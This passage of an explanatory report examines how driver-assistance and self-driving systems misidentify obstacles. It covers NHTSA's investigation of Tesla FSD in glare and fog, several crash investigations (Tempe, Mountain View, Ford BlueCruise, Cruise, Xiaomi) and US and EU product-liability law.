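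By March 2026 the regulator had linked the problem to nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

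Any camera can lose sight of the road in low sun. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect this and warn the driver in time. Two errors therefore have to occur together: perception misses the vehicle ahead, and the monitor fails to detect that the image is poor. The failure is then silent, or nearly so. Drivers in simulators need more than two seconds on average to take over, so an alert one second before impact is almost useless.

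NHTSA's summary does not mention a broken or dirty camera in any of the nine cars. Glare and dust make a sensing limitation the most obvious cause, but the public documents do not rule out a model error.

Crash records also exaggerate how often a monitor fails. If FSD warns the driver early and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate. The nine cases show that warnings are sometimes late or missing, but not how often this happens.

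### An update that might have helped in three crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and found that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had had it. Even by Tesla's own estimate, it would probably have made no difference to the other six. The three might still have happened, since an alert that comes half a second sooner can affect a crash without preventing it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

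The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the regulator believes this could have caused under-reporting for part of the period. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that investigators were also checking whether six other crashes were related.

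NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request lists the measurements that an outsider would need to judge a monitor.

| Information requested | What it could reveal |
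|---|---|
| Time from fog, glare or dust coming into view to its detection, and from detection to an alert | How much of the available time the monitor uses up |
| Time from an alert to FSD switching off | How long the driver has to respond |
| Confidence threshold for each alert | How much evidence of poor visibility the monitor needs |
| Correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the monitor | Whether fewer false alarms came at the price of more misses |
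| Greatest distance for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | The speed at which FSD could still stop in time |
| Time between the last visibility alert and each crash | Whether the driver had any chance to act |
| Miles driven each month in each mode | The crash rate |

NHTSA also asked which poor conditions the system can't recognise at all. In those conditions, the monitor would never raise an alert, so the other delays would be irrelevant.

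In one question, NHTSA asks Tesla about a document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. According to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, the title had not been public before. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes. It wants the emails, meeting notes and test records behind the document, and an explanation of how the document relates to changes in the monitor.

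The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the document is not public. It might describe crashes that radar would have prevented, or a proposal that later tests contradicted. Radar works well in fog, but the radar that Tesla removed would not necessarily have detected the vehicles in these crashes, because radar of that generation often had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a sign.

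### From a red warning with a chime to a silent yellow one

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why, and requested any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

A silent alert could have a reasonable motive, such as sparing drivers loud false alarms. But it works only if the driver looks at the screen, and a driver squinting into low sun has good reason to keep looking at the road. It also gives less help to drivers who have stopped paying attention, and they need the warning most.

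The letter links this to what drivers have read about the system. It quotes 15 public statements. In one, Elon Musk replied to a claim that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight by posting that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed that would have less reason to take over when visibility worsened. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

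### Tesla's position and the state of the investigation

Tesla's website states in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On that view, a driver who can see fog ahead should act without waiting for an alert. Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software must choose between their readings when they disagree. Sensors impaired by fog can indeed outvote a correct radar, but removing the radar also removes the disagreement that could have revealed the error.

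In April 2025 the company told investors that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the tests behind the claim and a list of the cars that have the feature. Even if the feature fully solved the glare problem, it would do little in thick dust or fog, which can block the light from a vehicle ahead before it reaches the camera.

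Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and failing to respond could bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for some of the answers, including the one on false alarms and unnecessary braking. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no public finding on whether the monitor is defective.

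### Recalls with no broken sensor

In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, issued a recall concerning smoke. Waymo issued recalls in June and November over closed lanes. None of the three involved a reported sensor fault, so on the available evidence all fall under ISO 21448.

But they may have different causes. Smoke could cause a sensing limitation by obscuring the view, or a model error if it was rare in the network's training data. At a closed lane, the car may also detect every cone and barrier correctly but fail to interpret them together as "do not enter". The object list would then contain no misidentification, and the mistake would lie in how the software interpreted the scene.

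A recall shows that a company accepted the need for a fix, but the type of fix is poor evidence of the cause. If new software makes a car slow down in smoke, the original problem may still have been that the lidar could not detect objects through the smoke. Similarly, Tesla changed its software in response to glare, which is an optical problem.

A better driver warning might help with FSD, but it would not help in the Zoox and Waymo cases, because those taxis have no driver.

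### Braking for something that is not there

A car can also brake hard on an empty road. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The agency had received 354 complaints in nine months and knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem. The investigation has since closed.

The type of error affects how much of it gets recorded, as the contrast with the visibility case shows. Drivers feel false braking each time and can complain about it, but a driver whose car has failed to detect the vehicle ahead may simply brake and forget about it. Of the nine visibility crashes, seven were identified through mandatory crash reports or the media, two through Tesla, and none through drivers' complaints to NHTSA. False braking would look like the larger problem in a count of complaints, while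 the visibility failures would look larger in a count of deaths.

The two errors are also linked, because a higher threshold for braking in glare can delay the response to a real vehicle. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for a list of every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, along with each change's effect on missed detections. Tesla requested six more weeks to compile the studies of whether those changes had worked.

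California's new rules may provide some data on hard braking by test cars. The DMV's February 2026 proposal would require companies to report braking of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. But braking for a child and braking for a shadow can both meet this definition, so someone would still have to check the recorded images to determine which had happened.

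### Crash reports with the explanation removed

NHTSA learned of most of the nine Tesla crashes through its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or level 2 driver assistance was in use. The order lets the regulator find patterns across many makes of car, but the public receives only part of each report.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep information confidential. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled on the Washington Post's request for the withheld information, as reported in Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge found that crash narratives and Tesla's hardware and software versions could stay secret because releasing them would harm the company's competitive position. NHTSA had not shown the same for data on the operating conditions for which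 the system was designed.

The protected fields would help most in finding a cause. The narrative might mention glare or a warning on the screen. The hardware version would show which cameras and computer the car had, and the software version would show whether it had received a particular update. Without these fields, an outside researcher can count crashes but can hardly separate model errors from sensor faults.

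Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but withheld the details, so the public record does not show whether the car misread the road, had a steering fault or did something else.

Tesla's reasons for secrecy are partly commercial. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argues that its answers on visibility would help competitors improve their vehicles and their methods of investigating failures. It adds that "nefarious actors" could use the material to damage its brand. The first argument has some merit, since a detailed account of how a monitor works has commercial value. But it also implies that other manufacturers could learn from Tesla's failures, which would be good for safety.

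Some answers have no public version. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) recorded that one of Tesla's replies was entirely confidential. NHTSA can still use such material, so secrecy limits outside scrutiny more than it limits the investigation.

### Reports without a common denominator

Even complete reports would be hard to turn into rates. NHTSA's public dashboard includes a warning that its crash counts are not adjusted for how much each fleet drives, according to Safe Self Drive's *The AV Monthly Supercut* (2026). A company with ten times as many cars on the road may have more crashes and still be safer. A crash rate for the visibility problem should be based on miles driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust, which are far fewer than total miles. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather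 or light.

Companies also differ in how well they detect their own crashes. One company can learn of a minor collision from detailed data its car sends, while another would hear of it only from a customer or the police. Better data collection can therefore make a fleet look worse. Poor labels, like Tesla's, can have the opposite effect by keeping relevant crashes out of an investigation. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's safety claims had exposed dangerous gaps in the agency's data collection. The letter relied on a Reuters investigation, which found the analysis behind those claims weak and misleading.

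### The errors that caused no crash

The largest gap concerns misidentifications that ended harmlessly. A level 2 car can miss a vehicle many times without a collision, because the driver brakes or the vehicle moves away. If every miss that nobody corrects leads to a crash, then

number of misses = number of crashes ÷ (1 − share of misses that drivers correct)

The table applies this to the nine visibility crashes, with illustrative values for how often drivers step in.

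| Share that drivers correct | Missed vehicles behind nine crashes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 900 |
| 99.9% | 9,000 |

All three rows give nine crashes, although the perception system in the last row makes 100 times as many errors as the one in the first. Crash counts can therefore fall when perception has not improved, for instance because drivers learn to distrust the system in low sun, and can rise without any change in the software if drivers become less attentive.

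Old-style disengagement reports recorded some of these corrected errors, at least for test cars with trained drivers. No comparable records exist for the millions of private cars with level 2 systems, whose owners take over without filing a report. Manufacturers could estimate how many such errors occur in these cars by searching their logs for moments when the driver braked hard and the software had detected nothing ahead. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for logs and video of crashes but not of near misses, so even complete answers might leave the error rate unknown.

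## Crash investigations and the records they depend on

Fleet records can show how many failures occurred, but they rarely contain enough detail to explain any one of them. After a serious crash, investigators can examine the car, download its stored data and question the manufacturer. How much they can learn depends largely on what the car recorded in the last few seconds before impact.

### What a car saves

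Nearly all new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, usually inside the module that controls the airbags. When a sudden deceleration triggers it, the recorder saves speed, braking, accelerator and steering data from the preceding seconds. In December 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required period from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 readings a second. But the US rules still require no data on driving automation, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A recorder can therefore meet the rules and show that nobody braked without showing whether the car had detected a hazard.

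To find the cause of a misidentification, investigators need other evidence as well.

| Evidence | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|
| Driving-mode record | Whether the person or the system was driving, and when that changed |
| Warnings shown | Whether the driver had a chance to react |
| Object list with confidence scores | Whether perception missed the object or the planner ignored it |
| Raw sensor data | Whether the data were good enough to detect the object |
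| Software version, including the network's weights | Which program to test |
| Fault codes and calibration history | Whether the car or a mechanic had already found a problem |
| The camera itself | Whether it was cracked, dirty or out of position |

UN Regulation 157 requires level 3 cars to keep a driving-mode record. The record includes the time of each activation, transition demand and minimal risk manoeuvre, among other events, but no camera images. According to the NTSB, the European Union also requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In practice, this requirement covers level 2 driving.

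The United States has no such requirement for level 2 cars, and the police may not learn that a system was on. In the New Jersey crash that Lambert describes, the police reported that the driver had lost control, although Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged. The reporting rule covers any crash in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so Tesla's report alone does not establish whether the driver or the system was steering when the car left the road.

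### Two Ford crashes with different records

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars ran into stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. The cars had the same BlueCruise hardware and software, but the NTSB recovered very different data from them.

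| Source of data | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | 5 seconds before impact | 5 seconds before impact |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds of gaze data and one image of the driver | 5 seconds of gaze data and one image of the driver |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | 2 seconds of detections before impact, and six small road images |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Ended 5.5 minutes before impact | Nothing from that journey |

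Ford suggested that a loss of power had stopped the San Antonio module from saving its data. However, police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB could not determine why the data was not saved. Investigators therefore do not know whether the camera or the radar ever detected the stationary Honda.

The Philadelphia data show much more clearly what happened. Two seconds before impact, the car was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, which probably then swerved out of the lane. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the car detected no vehicle. At 0.4 seconds, it detected a stationary car 15 metres away with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. By then, even full confidence could not have prevented the crash, because the car needed almost 60 metres to stop from 116 km/h with hard braking on a dry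 road.

A blocked camera is unlikely, because the module's checks for blockage gave normal results and a road image from one second before impact shows the stationary car about 30 metres ahead. But the saved images are only 120 by 160 pixels. If the longer side covers 60 degrees, a car 1.8 metres wide would be about nine pixels wide at that distance, too few to judge whether the original image was slightly blurred.

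Some entries are easy to misread. When the system detects no vehicle, it records the vehicle type as "moving" by default. The driver-monitoring system rated both drivers as attentive, although one was looking mostly at the central screen and the other was probably using a phone.

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect camera-and-radar braking of that generation to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence in such conditions. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control was also designed to ignore stationary vehicles so that it would not brake for signs and bridges, and both cars were going faster than that. A functional insufficiency is therefore the most likely explanation for both crashes. For San Antonio, this conclusion rests on how Ford designed the system, because there is no record of what that car detected.

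The investigators could not have read the BlueCruise data without Ford's help. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

### Finding the cause in five steps

If a car hits a lorry that was missing from the car's object list, and the raw images and software survive, investigators can narrow down the cause in five steps.

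1. *Inspect the sensor.* They look for cracks, dirt and moisture, measure the camera's angle and read its service history. The crash itself may have caused any damage, so they compare it with images from earlier in the journey. A crack that also appears in those images was there before the crash, but it may not have mattered, since most of the cracks that Ceccarelli and Secci simulated barely affected object detectors. A clean camera does not rule out condensation that has since dried.

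2. *Check the integrity of the data.* They look for missing or repeated frames, compare the sensors' timestamps, and compare the network's stored weights with the manufacturer's copy. A frozen feed or an altered weight proves that there was a computing fault, but not that the fault hid the lorry. If everything matches, a bit may still have flipped in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

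3. *Replay the recorded input through the same software on another computer.* If the lorry now appears on the object list, the car's own computer probably malfunctioned or ran late. If the software misses the lorry again, a computing fault becomes unlikely. A model error, a sensor fault and a sensing limitation all remain possible, because the recording includes any crack or glare. Investigators should repeat the replay many times, since small differences in timing or rounding can move a borderline score from 0.49 to 0.51.

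4. *Replay the input with the suspected fault removed.* If correcting a half-degree tilt makes the lorry appear in the right place, the tilt probably caused the error. Software can reverse a tilt almost exactly. Dirt and glare destroy information, so an editing program has to invent the missing pixels and may draw a clearer lorry than the camera could have recorded. It is safer to add the same dirt to clean images of similar lorries and check whether the network then misses them.

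5. *Test the model on similar clean scenes.* If the network often misses crossing lorries in good images, a model error can explain the crash without any other fault. If it finds the lorry in 100 scenes out of 100, its true miss rate in such scenes is probably below 3%, and something particular to the crash becomes more likely. This depends on which scenes the investigators count as similar.

Two causes can also combine. In a replay, the system might detect the lorry when investigators remove the crack from the image, and also when they leave the crack in and use a better network. Either change would then have prevented the miss, and investigators cannot determine from further replays which one to call the cause.

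Without raw images, investigators cannot carry out steps 3 and 4, and they can only guess at the exact conditions to reproduce in step 5. Compressed video helps only partly, because the network processed the original images.

If a later version of the software detects the lorry in the old images, those images contained enough information to detect it. But an update usually changes many things at once, so the test does not show why the old version failed. To investigate that, manufacturers would have to keep every version they release, with its weights and settings.

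The NTSB first asked the US government in 2017 to define what automated cars must record. NHTSA planned a rule but dropped it in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB asked again, this time for data on whether a level 2 system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave and which faults it detected. Investigators could use these data to establish who was driving, but they could not replay the crash because the list does not include camera images.

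### Tempe: a pedestrian the car detected but never recognised

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the system's data.

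| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
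| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The system tracked an object in roughly the right place for more than five seconds, but it misclassified the object and predicted the wrong path. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and so lost its direction of travel. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved about 6 metres between the first detection and the emergency, easily enough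 to show that she was crossing.

In the Tempe crash, the system classified the pedestrian early and repeatedly, but discarded the history it needed for a correct prediction. The data fit this explanation better than the one in *Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024), which uses the crash as an example of AI that takes too long to produce a result.

Uber's braking policy made things worse. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

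When the emergency began, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 22 metres from the woman. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the second limit from 5 to 20. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

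Uber also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real benefit might have been smaller.

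The operator, who was the last safeguard, looked down towards the centre console 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the recording suggests. A recording can therefore understate what a driver could have seen, which is another reason for caution when using one to judge visibility.

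The Tempe investigation comes closest to following the five-step procedure. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that Uber had calibrated the sensors five days before the crash and that the system reported no sensor or system failures during the journey. A system can fail to detect its own faults, but the radar and the lidar each detected an object where the woman was, which is good evidence against a sensor fault.

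Uber then replayed the crash using its software from September 2018. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. It included the new rules for tracking and braking as well as other changes, so we cannot tell from this test which change made the difference.

The two NTSB reports also describe this test differently. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, while the final report describes one of the scene and the woman's known positions. If Uber used the original data, the test shows that the data were good enough for her to be recognised. A reconstructed scene would be weaker evidence, because it might be cleaner than what the sensors recorded.

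### Williston and Mountain View: what the Teslas recorded

Tesla's explanation of the 2016 Williston crash involved the radar as well as the camera. According to Shoker and colleagues, the radar filtered out the white trailer as an overhead road sign. On this account, the radar received an echo from the trailer, but the software discarded it to prevent false braking. The investigators had no images of the truck to replay, so they could not test whether a different network would have found the trailer.

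In March 2019, another Tesla drove into the side of a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. This time Tesla gave the NTSB about six seconds of video from the forward camera. Such video would at least let investigators check whether the trailer was visible.

On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot misread the road and entered the gore, the paved triangle between a highway and an exit. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 114 km/h, and the driver died. The car caught fire, but investigators recovered data from a memory card in its media unit. According to CollisionWeek's *NTSB says Tesla crash investigation demonstrates limitations todays ADAS systems* (2020), Autopilot began steering left 5.9 seconds and about 170 metres before the impact.

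GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that the system had lost track of the lane lines at about this point. Around 3.5 seconds before impact, it detected the lines along the edges of the gore, with the car almost centred between them. It had apparently misidentified the gore as a lane. The car then sped up towards its set speed of 121 km/h without warning the driver or braking for the barrier.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the vehicle's steering to "system limitations". The driver did not respond, according to the report, because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. "System limitations" could mean either a model error or a sensing limitation. The report includes a photograph of a faded lane marking at the site, and worn paint gives even a working camera little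 contrast. To tell which kind of limitation was involved, investigators would need to run the software on images of the same road with fresh paint.

### Cruise: a car that misjudged its own collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

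In January 2024, a law firm published its own report alongside an analysis that Cruise had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to reduce risk after a side impact by moving the car out of traffic, but after a frontal collision with a person the car should have stayed where it was. The manoeuvre caused further injury.

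A side camera captured the woman's lower legs while she was under the car. The system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The failure was therefore probably in the software, including its assumptions about where a pedestrian can be, rather than a blocked camera. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023.

Exponent had access to far more data than an outsider would get, although Cruise was paying for the work.

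### Xiaomi: two to four seconds from warning to impact

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province, China, killing three people. Xiaomi's timeline, published three days later, shows the car driving itself at 116 km/h until 22:44:24, when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took control one second later, steering and partly pressing the brake. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, after slowing to about 97 km/h.

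The driver responded faster than the 2.72-second average in takeover studies, but still crashed. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 106 metres with a one-second reaction and braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is close to the greatest distance the car could have covered in four seconds. If only two seconds remained, even immediate full braking would not have stopped the car in time.

Drivers had even less time to react in other crashes. According to Consumer Reports, a Tesla on Autopilot in Culver City, California, detected a stopped fire truck in January 2018 and displayed a warning 0.49 seconds before hitting it. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

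Xiaomi's timeline does not explain why the warning came so late. The network may have failed to recognise the barriers, or darkness may have hidden them from a working camera. The SU7 version in the crash had no lidar, which could have detected the barriers in the dark. Xiaomi also said that the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so a design limit may have contributed. Without the images, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations apply.

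### A camera that nobody recalibrated

Clear cases of a faulty camera are hard to find in crash reports. Shoker and colleagues list one incident from Newfoundland in 2018, in which an Acura MDX with lane-keeping assistance tried to leave its lane, sometimes towards oncoming traffic. They attribute the problem, which appeared after a windscreen replacement, to a failure to calibrate the camera afterwards.

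The explanation is plausible, because the camera's view is through the windscreen and even a small change in its angle shifts the apparent position of the lane. It would be easy to test by calibrating the camera and driving the same road again, but the entry does not describe such a test, or a crash. The entry is also second-hand, and the same table gives the wrong year for Mountain View, so the details need checking against the original report.

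### Can AI find the cause automatically?

Doing the five steps by hand is slow, and a large fleet can produce thousands of failures. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that can process both images and text, to automate part of the work for end-to-end driving models.

Experts described the causes of a sample of failures, and software grouped their descriptions into categories. For each new failure, a vision-language model receives the video with the driving system's detections, predictions and planned path drawn on it. The model chooses a category, then explains the failure in more detail. The researchers used two stages because a single question gave less accurate results. A second AI model then generates training videos of similar situations.

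Retraining on these videos corrected 62.5% of the failures in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and 49.8% in a private one. These figures do not measure how often the diagnosis was right, because extra videos of cyclists at night could improve a driving model even if the original failure had nothing to do with cyclists or darkness.

The failures Ma and colleagues counted were planned paths that would have hit an object in the recorded data, not actual crashes. Labels gave the position of every object in that data, but crash investigators have no such labels. The method is also limited to causes found in its sample, so it could identify a cracked lens or a flipped bit only if the experts had included such a case. Otherwise it would give a wrong category or none, and a fluent explanation could make a wrong category look convincing.

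Software of this kind could sort through a fleet's near misses and suggest a cause for each. Engineers could then test each suggestion by replaying the recorded data. More capable models will probably make better suggestions, but they cannot recover images the car never saved.

### A few severe and selected crashes

Investigators choose crashes that are deadly or unusual, so their reports overrepresent high speeds and inattentive drivers. Federal investigators rarely examine a scraped bumper caused by a dirty camera. The reports also contain no cases in which a driver noticed the error and braked in time to avoid a crash.

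The choice also depends on which crashes are reported. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 of the level 2 crash reports in NHTSA's database, about 85% of the total, while no other carmaker had filed more than 99. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to Tesla's cars reporting crashes automatically, and suspects that many crashes involving other makes go unreported.

These cases therefore cannot show how common each cause is. None was clearly due to a computing fault, but a brief computing fault is the hardest cause to detect afterwards, especially when the car has saved no raw data to replay.

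| Case | Most likely cause | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | System not built to recognise crossing trailers | Design of the camera and radar software | Whether poor contrast contributed; no images of the truck |
| Tempe, 2018 | Wrong classification, made worse by the tracking and braking rules | Detailed system data; test on newer software | Which software change would have prevented the crash |
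| Mountain View, 2018 | Gore mistaken for a lane | Record of steering and lane lines | Whether faded paint or the network was the main problem |
| Newfoundland, 2018 | Uncalibrated camera | Problem appeared after a windscreen replacement | Second-hand account with no test described |
| Cruise, 2023 | Collision wrongly classified as a side impact | Sensor data and camera images | Cruise paid for the analysis |
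| San Antonio, 2024 | Design limit on detecting stationary vehicles | Ford's description of the system | No record of what the car detected |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Design limit on detecting stationary vehicles | Two seconds of detections; normal camera checks | Images too small to judge their original quality |
| Xiaomi, 2025 | Unknown; the obstacle warning came too late | Manufacturer's timeline | No public sensor data |

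## Who is held responsible in law, in court and in public opinion

Crash investigators look for the cause of a misidentification, while a court has to decide who must pay for the harm. The cause does not always affect who pays. If a car hits a child because it failed to detect her, her family may not care whether the network or the lens was at fault, as long as one company is liable for both. But if a garage fitted the camera at the wrong angle, the cause may determine whether the family sues the garage or the carmaker.

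### Negligence, product defects and failure to warn

Injured people mainly use three kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, they must show that someone owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. They can bring this claim against almost anyone, including a driver who was looking at a phone, a garage that skipped a calibration, or a taxi company that sent out a car with a muddy sensor.

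Negligence law is poorly suited to model errors, because a network can miss a lorry even if its developers were careful. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, note that a developer can use its safety case as evidence that it took reasonable care. They add that engineers have not yet agreed on what counts as good practice in machine learning, which leaves a court without a clear standard for judging the developer.

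Product liability avoids this problem because it concerns the product's condition, so the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. American courts distinguish a manufacturing defect, in which one car departs from its intended design, from a design defect, which affects every car of that type.

Florida courts use two tests for design defects, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

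The third claim is failure to warn. A product that works as designed can still be defective if its maker did not adequately warn users of a danger. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings follows similar reasoning, although it is a regulator's inquiry, not a claim for damages.

### Who may have to answer for each cause

| What went wrong | Who may have to answer | What the claimant may struggle to prove |
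|---|---|---|
| The network missed a lorry in a clear image | Carmaker, software supplier | That the design was unsafe, since every network makes some errors |
| The camera was misaligned when the car left the factory | Carmaker, camera supplier | That the misalignment was there before the sale |
| A garage replaced the windscreen and did not calibrate the camera | Garage; carmaker if the car should have detected the error | The camera's angle before the crash |
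| The owner ignored a warning about a dirty camera | Owner or driver; carmaker if the car should have refused to drive itself | That the warning appeared in time |
| The car's computer froze | Carmaker, supplier of the chip or software | That a brief fault occurred at all |
| Low sun blinded a working camera | Driver at level 2; carmaker if the system gave no usable warning | That a warning would have changed the outcome |
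| A driverless taxi set off with mud on a sensor | Fleet operator, carmaker | Who had the duty to inspect and clean it |

The difference between a model error and a sensor fault matters most when a fault arises after the sale. In Florida, a claimant suing under strict product liability must show that the defect existed both at the time of the accident and while the manufacturer still had the product. A weakness in the original network meets that condition because the carmaker sold the car with it, but a lens cracked by a stone two years after the sale does not.

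Whether the fault lies in the hardware or the model also affects which type of defect a claimant can allege. A badly mounted camera in one car is a manufacturing defect, and the claimant can compare it with the design drawings. A network that misses crossing lorries is the same in every car, so the claimant has to challenge the design, which in Florida requires expert testimony.

A carmaker cannot always avoid liability by blaming a cracked or dirty sensor. The claimant can argue that the car should have had a monitor that detected the problem and turned off self-driving, so a sensor fault can lead to a claim about software. This argument is stronger for mud, which production cars can already detect, than for a flipped bit that lasted a tenth of a second.

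### The European Union's new rules

European Union member states must write *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products newly placed on the market from that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern cars sold earlier, so courts will use both for years.

The directive counts software as a product. Under Article 8, the carmaker is liable for damage from a defective component that it built into the car or allowed someone else to integrate, and the component's maker can be liable too. A pedestrian who can show that the car was defective can therefore claim from the carmaker whether the defect lay in the camera, the computer or the network. The companies can argue afterwards about who pays what share.

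A camera supplier has a defence if the defect comes from the car's design or from the carmaker's instructions. For example, the carmaker might mount a working camera where spray constantly covers it. Under a special rule for small software firms, a carmaker can agree in the contract not to reclaim money from such a supplier, but the injured person can still claim against both.

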